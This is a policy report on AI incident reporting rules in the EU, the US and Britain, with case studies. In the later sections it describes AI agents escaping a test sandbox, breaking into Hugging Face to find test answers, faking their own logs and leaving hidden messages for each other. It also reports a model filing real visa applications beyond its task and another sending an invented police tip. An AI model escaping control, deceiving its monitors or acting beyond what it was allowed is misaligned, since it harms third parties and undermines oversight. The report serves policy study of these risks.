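The 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked legislators that year to add such duties, and The Future Society later proposed stricter rules for more capable models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its position. ChatGPT's success probably persuaded more legislators than either group's papers did, though the groups had proposals ready when legislators became more interested.

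Parliament's position of June 2023 would have put these models in the public database. Providers would have had to disclose the computing power and training time they used and the models' results on public benchmarks. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models that autumn, and the final law moved most of this information out of public view.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that a model meets the threshold if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would pass that number in under twelve days, compared with almost four months for the American threshold of 10^26. A provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, but it must still notify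 the Commission. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider has not reported, it can classify the model as posing a systemic risk on its own initiative.

SB 53 requires no such notice, and President Trump revoked the federal order that did. The European notice is therefore the most direct result so far for campaigners who want governments to know about large training runs. Outsiders learn much less, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection, but need not disclose how much computation each one took to train.

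### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office and published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its safety and security chapter. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who had co-written the Kolt paper on what developers should report. Research institutes therefore had a more direct role in this text than the sponsors of SB 53 had in the final negotiations in California, although AI companies also commented on the drafts.

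act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by a network of European law firms, summarises the deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

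The developer must update its report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting period, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes for critical infrastructure.

The five-day rule gives campaigners a requirement they lost in the United States, where none of the three state laws makes a developer report stolen weights until somebody is hurt. The Code's categories also cover the hypothetical case of an agent that does $900 million of damage to a payroll company, which SB 53 probably would not cover.

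EU reports are also fuller than those under SB 53, which requires little more than a "short and plain statement". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the required contents, which include the chain of events, the people affected, the model's role in the incident, the developer's corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. Developers that follow the Code must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other firms a clear way to report problems. This makes it harder for a developer to claim it was unaware of an incident already listed in the AI Incident Database.

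Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the Code must also send the AI Office a "Model Report". According to ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, the report covers the model's characteristics, the developer's assessment of systemic risks and the measures taken against them. Kolt and colleagues had worried that firms might test less if they had to hand over the results. The Act makes this less likely because Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The public may see a summary of the report, but only if publication is needed to deal with a systemic risk.

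Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A firm that does not sign must still report serious incidents under Article 55, but it can argue about what "without undue delay" means. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law.

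### Fines, tests and investigations

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. If the earlier formula uses this fine and the same invented costs of $20 million for reporting and $100 million in further losses, reporting costs less than staying silent once the chance of discovery exceeds about 3%, compared with about 20% under SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. Even a firm that would lose only the fine has a financial reason to report under the European rule, but not under SB 53. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, especially for a first offence, so the difference is probably smaller in practice.

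A bigger weakness is that the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a laboratory's closed test may therefore fall outside the law, unless the same model is already on the EU market or the escape counts as real-world testing. OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the break-in at Hugging Face, but that does not show that the law required it to. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends that reporting rules in both the EU and the American states explicitly cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also criticises the EU for not requiring independent investigations of incidents or routine sharing of lessons between developers. Without an independent investigation, the AI Office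 depends heavily on the developer's own analysis of what went wrong.

### The Omnibus and the attempt to cut the register

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to make the Act simpler and cheaper to follow. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the original proposal would have removed the duty to register a system that its provider had assessed as not high-risk.

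Under the change, the provider would still have had to document its assessment and show it to regulators on request, but a regulator can only request an assessment if it knows that the system exists. For example, a firm might sell software that ranks benefit applicants for a fraud check and decide that the software performs only a preparatory task. Without registration, neither the regulator nor the applicants would have an obvious way to find out that the firm had exempted it. A firm unsure whether it qualified would also have had more reason to claim the exemption, because nobody was likely to check.

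Digital rights groups objected that providers could exempt themselves in secret. More than a hundred civil-society organisations and trade unions had already called on the Commission to drop the wider Omnibus package when drafts leaked earlier that November. In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's official privacy watchdogs, also advised against removing the duty, warning that removing it would encourage providers to claim the exemption improperly.

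Parliament and the Council restored the registration duty. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists it among the safeguards that their political agreement reinstated, and the text in force since 27 July 2026 describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The groups' argument prevailed, but the watchdogs had made it too, and legislators may have given more weight to official advice. The groups also had the advantage of defending an existing law. Parliament and the Council must both agree to delete a duty, so its defenders need only one of them to refuse, while campaigners for a new duty need both to agree.

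The Commission did get a shorter form. The Omnibus deleted two of the nine items that providers had to enter for an exempted system: a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and the list of EU countries where it was available. The public can still see the system's name, its purpose and the legal condition the provider relies on, but not the provider's reasoning.

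Without the list of countries, a Polish campaigner cannot learn from the database that exempted software is on sale in Poland. A welfare office that uses the software makes no entry of its own, because public authorities have to register only their use of high-risk systems. Providers of exempted police and migration systems disclose even less, since they do not have to state which condition they rely on, even in the secure section.

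### Later dates and a larger role for the AI Office

The Omnibus also sends some incident reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This applies when a provider builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If OpenAI sold recruitment software built on one of its own models, for example, the AI Office would learn of serious incidents with both the software and the model. Some systems stay under national supervision, including systems for critical infrastructure or the courts that a provider builds on its own model.

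For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also inspect business premises, order firms to keep data and fine them for misleading answers. It can use these powers, which Cal OES lacks, to check firms' reports. The law requires "adequate resources" for the work but sets no budget.

The postponement was a bigger loss for the campaigners than the shorter form. The Commission explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its AI Act help site, duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not formally postpone the articles on registration and serious incidents, which have applied since August 2026. But it postponed the rules that classify a system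 as high-risk, so until those rules apply, providers probably have nothing to register or report under the articles.

A provider does not have to bring a high-risk system under the Act if it was already on the market when the new rules start, unless its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers further copies of the same system, so a firm could keep selling an old version for years, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Fraud-detection software that a welfare office bought in 2026 may stay out of the database until then, almost nine years after the digital rights groups asked for public authorities to be included.

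## What can be won without a new law, and does it last?

A law like the AI Act takes years to pass, but an official who already has the power to demand information can use it within weeks. American and British officials have obtained reports on training runs, robotaxi crashes and government algorithms this way. In October 2026 the White House told developers to report incidents immediately, but it did not say which law required them to.

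### Training runs and the Defense Production Act

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. One section allows the president to require firms to provide information, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey military suppliers. Biden gave the department 90 days to start using it to demand information from AI developers.

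Under the order, a firm that was training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe the training and how it protected the work from theft and sabotage. It also had to say who held the model's weights and share the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order therefore made firms disclose information about capabilities, but it did not require them to report incidents.

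Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre, or about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, but a month is more realistic because chips run well below their maximum in practice. Officials could check these reports against those on training runs. If a firm reported a cluster of this size but no large training run, they could ask what the cluster was for. A cluster is also harder to hide than a training run, because it needs a large building and as much electricity as a small city.

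The idea came more from people close to government than from a public campaign. In July 2023, researchers at GovAI and elsewhere proposed that developers of the most capable models register with the government and report to it. In December, Politico reported that RAND, a research institute with long ties to the Defense Department, had helped draft the order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and its head, Jason Matheny, had earlier founded CSET with money from the same funder. But security officials were already worried about advanced AI and had asked RAND for analysis, so they might have wanted a reporting duty anyway.

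The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, including on their safety tests. The department later described a pilot survey, but it has not published how many firms answered, which ones, or what they reported. Leaks were unlikely, because the act restricts the release of confidential information and makes it a crime for officials to break that rule. A firm that wilfully refused to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for an AI developer. The act also allows up to a year in prison, which might worry an executive more.

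In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the survey routine. Every quarter, a firm would have had to notify the department if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the firm would have had 30 days to answer. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time, so outsiders can infer very little from the estimate about how many had already filed a report.

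Opponents argued that Congress had not meant a law about military supplies to cover commercial software. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. The department never completed the rule. Outside estimates suggest that xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, was one of the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If so, the reporting duty ended just before it would have started to cover released models as well as plans.

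Trump did not change the Defense Production Act, so officials kept their legal power but lost their instructions to use it. His administration later became interested in some of the same information. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the White House began to consider safety reviews for new models. Many of the ideas under discussion had already been in Biden's order, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

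### Crash reports and the Cruise case

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), America's road-safety regulator, can demand information from carmakers when it looks for defects. In June 2021 it used this power to issue a "standing general order" to 108 companies that made or operated cars with automated driving. The order covered fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

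A company had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it and update the report after ten days. A crash counted as serious if, for example, somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The requirement applied if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company could not avoid reporting because its software had switched off just before impact. Robotaxi operators also had to report minor crashes every month. The maximum penalty was over $22,000 a day for each violation, up to about $115 million for a related series of violations.

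Road-safety groups and the federal board that investigates transport accidents had pressed NHTSA for years to collect better data on automated driving. Several fatal crashes involving Autopilot had strengthened their case. NHTSA itself decided to use its investigative power, which required no vote in Congress or long rule-making process.

NHTSA publishes the reports as a data file. The first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving automated vehicles. The figures can't be used to rank the companies by safety, because they don't show how far each company's cars had driven. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some rivals learn of a crash only if a customer complains, so a company with better monitoring can look more dangerous. Companies may ask NHTSA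 to keep parts of a report confidential, and Tesla has withheld its descriptions of the crashes.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 tested the order. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software had not recognised that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

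Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left the dragging out of both that report and its ten-day update. An investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than a hundred employees already knew about the dragging. It also found that staff had tried to show officials the full video in meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The investigators blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators rather than a plan to deceive.

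California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, then asked Cruise for the complete footage. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties over the following year: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It also recalled its 950 cars, lost its chief executive and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. The omission explains only part of these losses, since General Motors cited growing competition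 and the cost of expanding, and the crash would have hurt Cruise even if it had reported everything. But the losses support the earlier calculation, in which the further loss from exposure matters much more than the fine.

Exposure was also much more likely than it would be after a model's escape inside a laboratory. The crash happened on a city street, with an injured woman, emergency crews and a video, and several agencies compared what Cruise had told them. The order still made an important difference because it required Cruise to file a federal report. The company could have given reporters a partial account without committing that offence.

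Reuters reported that Trump's transition team wanted to scrap NHTSA's crash-reporting order. Tesla disliked the order, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump. NHTSA instead narrowed the order in April 2025. Companies now have five days rather than one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car was towed, and robotaxi operators can leave out crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had filed some reports months late and blamed a fault in its data collection. The regulator was therefore still enforcing the order under a president with close ties to the company that had most wanted to end it.

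### Britain's register of government algorithms

Britain's public register covers government bodies that use algorithms, not the firms that develop them. After students protested in August 2020, the government withdrew school exam grades that an algorithm had adjusted. The same month, the Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove took it to court. That November, the government's advisory body on data ethics recommended that public bodies publish information about algorithms that significantly affect decisions about people.

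The government published a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in November 2021. Each record has a short explanation for the public and a longer part that describes the tool's supplier, data, role in decisions and risks. The standard was voluntary at first, and few public bodies used it. In February 2024 ministers announced that departments would have to use it. This was a policy rather than a law, so it needed no vote in Parliament, and a department that ignores it faces no fine.

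Many departments ignored it at first. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had added a record since the announcement, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough. More records appeared the next month. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee still counted only 33, while an unofficial register run by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, listed more than 50 government tools. Departments have published more records since.

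The charity compiled its list partly through freedom-of-information requests, which public bodies must answer by law. In December 2024, documents obtained this way showed that a model used to find fraud in benefit claims selected people from some groups, including certain ages and nationalities, more often than others. The official register did not list that model at the time. In this case, the legal right to request information was therefore more useful than a policy that told departments to volunteer it.

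A private member's bill from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, would have legally required such records, but it did not pass. The policy has lasted, but because it is not law, ministers can change its scope or stop enforcing it without asking Parliament.

### The campaign for British incident reports

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, wanted the government to learn about failures as well. Shaffer Shane argued in its June 2024 policy paper, *AI incident reporting*, that Britain's technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. Britain leaves AI largely to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance. Some of them collect incident reports, but the paper found those reports probably would not capture new kinds of harm from the most advanced models.

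The Centre cited more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014 and wanted officials to learn of new dangers through an established process rather than from the news.

Shaffer Shane made three requests modest enough for ministers to meet without a new law. The first was a system for government bodies to report incidents in their own use of AI, perhaps by adding a section to the transparency standard. If a benefits office's software wrongly stopped people's payments, for example, the office would tell a central body and possibly the public. The second was for regulators and experts to review where the worst gaps were. The third was enough staff in the technology department to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

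The paper did not ask ministers to immediately compel AI developers to report. A department can order its own offices to file reports, but it would probably need new legislation to impose a general duty on private firms. Starting with the public sector would also let officials learn what a useful report looks like.

The paper came out eight days before a general election. That July, the new Labour government promised to legislate on developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no law that requires them to report incidents. Ministers also do not appear to have accepted the easiest request. Under the transparency standard, public bodies are asked to describe possible risks and how they reduce them, but not what has gone wrong. A cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 proposed making data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems report incidents.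 That would cover an attack on a data centre, but not necessarily a model that misbehaved while the data centre worked normally.

The Centre had a specific proposal and an official template to attach it to, but no single British event forced ministers to respond. As far as the public record shows, the expert case was not enough to start even a voluntary pilot. The White House acted much faster in October 2026, when it had a developer's incident to respond to.

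### The visa forms

The White House's earlier plans had largely overlooked incident reports. In September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's new framework for advanced AI had no process for firms to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer had exposed this gap. The White House kept the framework secret, and even the firms it consulted were mostly relying on memory of what it contained.

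Late that month the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, which he called "morally binding". On 4 October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, the task force's job included reviewing how firms report breaches to federal authorities and how to improve that reporting under existing law.

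Four days later, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed visa applications. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete application in May 2026 and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

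The department might have noticed 20 incomplete applications, but it would have had little reason to suspect an AI model. Only Anthropic had the transcripts that showed where they came from. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of how it found these and other cases. Anthropic said it began in July by reviewing records of cybersecurity tests in which models should have had no internet access. It then widened the search to tests in which models were deliberately given access, and to less serious behaviour.

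In another case, on 18 July, a Claude model sent an invented tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police through a website, where a spam filter caught it. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery, as in California, affects only the nine days. To shorten the first 72, a law would have to require developers to monitor their models or search their logs.

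Anthropic's disclosure was voluntary, and none of the three state laws would clearly have required it. The forms injured nobody, caused no catastrophe, and do not appear to have involved a model that deceived its developer to escape its controls. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing later that month. That gave it a reason to delay bad news, but also a reason to publish it early, because misleading investors is illegal under securities law. It is not publicly known which reason mattered more to Anthropic.

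### The White House's demand

The task force responded on Friday 9 October, a day after Anthropic contacted the State Department. It said that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair the harm and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it added. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a further warning that the government would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. The task force also demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and the organisations affected.

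*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. But the statement left out most of what makes a reporting duty work. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports, citing Axios, that the statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. The word "immediately" also leaves unclear whether the clock starts when a model misbehaves, when software flags a transcript or when an employee confirms what happened.

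At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, to design a process. The White House described it as "early warnings and systemized notifications" about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other issues, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, leads one on law enforcement. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

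The next day three federal bodies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, its central definition is of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the firm. The guidance excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, because those are misuse of the system.

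The visa forms probably fit this definition, though a developer could argue that 20 incomplete applications were not "significant". The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. It gives developers channels to report control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It also advises them to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, look for the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

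As written, the guidance is much closer to what campaigners wanted than the definition in SB 53. It covers internal use, escapes that hurt nobody, and early warnings, but developers are free to ignore it. It matches advice GovAI gave a month earlier, though nothing public shows that the agencies took it from GovAI, and they could have drawn the same lesson from the summer's break-ins.

### Does it bind anyone?

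"If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said on 17 October about AI products that hack other organisations' websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The same article says the task force is considering mandatory reporting requirements, which implies that the demand of 9 October had not created any. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had still not announced any by mid-November.

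The government can still put some pressure on firms without a new law. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. If a company publicly promised to report incidents and then concealed one, the FTC could argue that it had deceived consumers. That case would be slower and less certain than one under a law that required a report by a certain date. Trump could also order another survey under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force, but doing so would be awkward because he revoked Biden's order.

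The demand also risked discouraging the behaviour it called for. Anthropic searched its own records and came forward, and within a day the government publicly warned it and its competitors. Any developer that had not searched, or had found something and said nothing, received the same general warning but none of the embarrassing publicity. Firms will be more willing to report if the process offers them protection, such as the safe harbour the FAA gives pilots.

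The administration turned to legal protection in November, but accounts differ on whom it would cover. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that task force officials advised agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies attacked because AI has overwhelmed their defences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* supports Geller's account, describing options to help banks, energy firms and other critical services report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

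The difference matters because a bank that reports a break-in may not know which model attacked it or why. If the relief covers only victims, it would not have helped Anthropic when the company reported the visa forms.

Michael told the November meeting that he was making progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. On 3 December the White House announced several deadlines under the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and aimed to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. It lists no deadline for an incident-reporting system. These deadlines are voluntary too, although a firm that misses one breaks a specific public promise.

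### What lasts

Executive action was fast in each of the American cases. Commerce began to compel reports within about three months of Biden's order, crash reports reached NHTSA within weeks, and the White House answered Anthropic in a day. In California, almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and SB 53 taking effect. AI changes so quickly that a law's thresholds or definitions can be out of date by the time it takes effect two years later.

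A new law is also harder to undo. The European Union needed eight months to postpone parts of the AI Act, while Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement with one signature. A law can lose much of its effect without being repealed if officials stop enforcing it, but campaigners can still point to the duty it imposes.

Congress had given both the Commerce Department and NHTSA the powers they used, so legal authority alone does not explain why the crash order survived. It probably survived partly because collecting crash data is part of NHTSA's ordinary work, whereas Biden's order was a prominent presidential policy that his opponent had promised to repeal. Publishing the data probably helped too. Researchers and journalists use the crash data, and Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, uses it to argue that its cars are safer than human drivers. They would have noticed and objected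 if the data had stopped. Nobody outside government had seen the reports on training runs, so few people lost anything they had been using.

Two cases are not enough to prove that published reports last longer. Britain's register is public and has survived, but partly because it requires so little. Still, a campaign that seeks executive action has reason to ask for some information to be published, such as a yearly count of large training runs, because outsiders would then have something to defend when the government changes. This is true even if developers share less detail as a result.

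Definitions in a temporary order can also outlast it. SB 1047 adopted the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order about three months after he signed it, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois still use that threshold. The new federal guidance could have a similar effect. If developers follow its definition of a near miss, they will find it harder to tell a state legislature that nobody could report such events. But they could also cite the federal process, even if it remains voluntary, as a reason for states not to impose their own duties.

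## What did the reporting laws bring to light in 2026?

None of the AI break-ins that made news in 2026 is known to have come to light through a legally required report. California's SB 53 had applied since 1 January and the EU's rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. According to GovAI, the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, the companies whose systems AI agents had entered, and government evaluators.

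### How the Hugging Face break-in came out

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a Politico report that the agents were active on the internet from 9 to 13 July.

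Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 16 July, Hugging Face published an account of more than 17,000 automated actions, but could not identify whose agents had carried them out. OpenAI's technical report dates the company's discovery to 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

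Hugging Face was unusually well placed to notice an AI intruder because AI is its business. But the safety rules of the leading closed models stopped them from processing the attack data, so the company finished its investigation with a Chinese model it could run itself. A witness from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described this at the hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Another witness, from the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, expected that identifying which attacks a frontier model had launched would be very difficult. A water company or school district might never discover that an AI agent had been in its network.

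OpenAI had seen warning signs before July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, told the hearing that OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. A report would have been most useful at that point, because officials could have asked about the tests before the agents reached another company. SB 53 does not require developers to report such near misses.

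OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, but the company probably could not have kept the matter quiet, because Hugging Face had already published its account and was studying the attack. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a high chance of discovery makes reporting cheaper even without a fine.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help respond to the break-in, and gave two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to study the agents' behaviour. John Lindsay, who leads OpenAI's strategic security work, told the hearing that the company was not there to "mark our own homework".

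Much of what the public knows about the agents comes from the researchers' late-August report. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the activity it had detected in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them.

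Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures". He wanted to know what the company knew and when.

The investigation Cruise commissioned after its robotaxi crash did answer that question about Cruise. Cruise had just lost its driverless permits and needed to regain regulators' trust, whereas no regulator could take away OpenAI's right to train models. Outsiders still learned more from the limited OpenAI investigation than they would have from OpenAI's account alone.

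### The four tests in SB 53

Two Assembly committees held the hearing on 10 August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any reports under SB 53. He replied that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not explain which threshold he meant, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and his answer can be checked against each.

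The first kind concerns stealing or tampering with a model's weights. The agents are not known to have taken any weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt, so this part of the law does not apply.

The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The break-in resembled the conduct in the law's definition, since the agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the definition covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage. It excludes losses in a company's share value, so a collapse in Hugging Face's valuation would not have counted. A campaigner could argue that smaller harm is enough if the event might foreseeably have become a catastrophe. That reading is strained, because a risk of a billion-dollar loss materialises only if the loss happens.

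The third is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so whether OpenAI lost control of its agents matters under SB 53 only if someone was physically hurt. OpenAI did lose control in the ordinary sense, but Lindsay told the committees that the term has "technical and legal meanings" and declined to classify the incident until the company had finished investigating.

The fourth kind, deception, is a much closer fit. It requires that a model deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. METR found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which probably meets that requirement.

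The deception must also happen outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and nothing public suggests that it was meant to provoke the agents into deceiving OpenAI. A better example of an excluded test is one from April, also described by KQED, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system.

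Finally, the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents were seeking test answers and did limited damage. The state could answer that agents which falsify their logs and enter another company's systems unprompted are more likely to cause a serious cyberattack. The law does not define how large an increase is "material", so Cal OES's conclusion is defensible but far from inevitable. The September 2025 amendments added this condition. Under the July 2025 draft, the faked logs would probably have been enough.

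Snow gave his answer about two weeks before METR published its findings. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why the deception in this incident did not qualify as reportable.

Others overlooked deception too. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that a loss of control had to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage to count, although one injury is enough under the law. The committees' background paper mentioned only death, injury and damage over $1 billion. If the legislators who oversee the law misread its definition, a developer deciding whether to report can easily choose the reading that suits it.

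### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his bill SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in because of its "multiple state pathways". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version sent to the governor, largely supports his claim.

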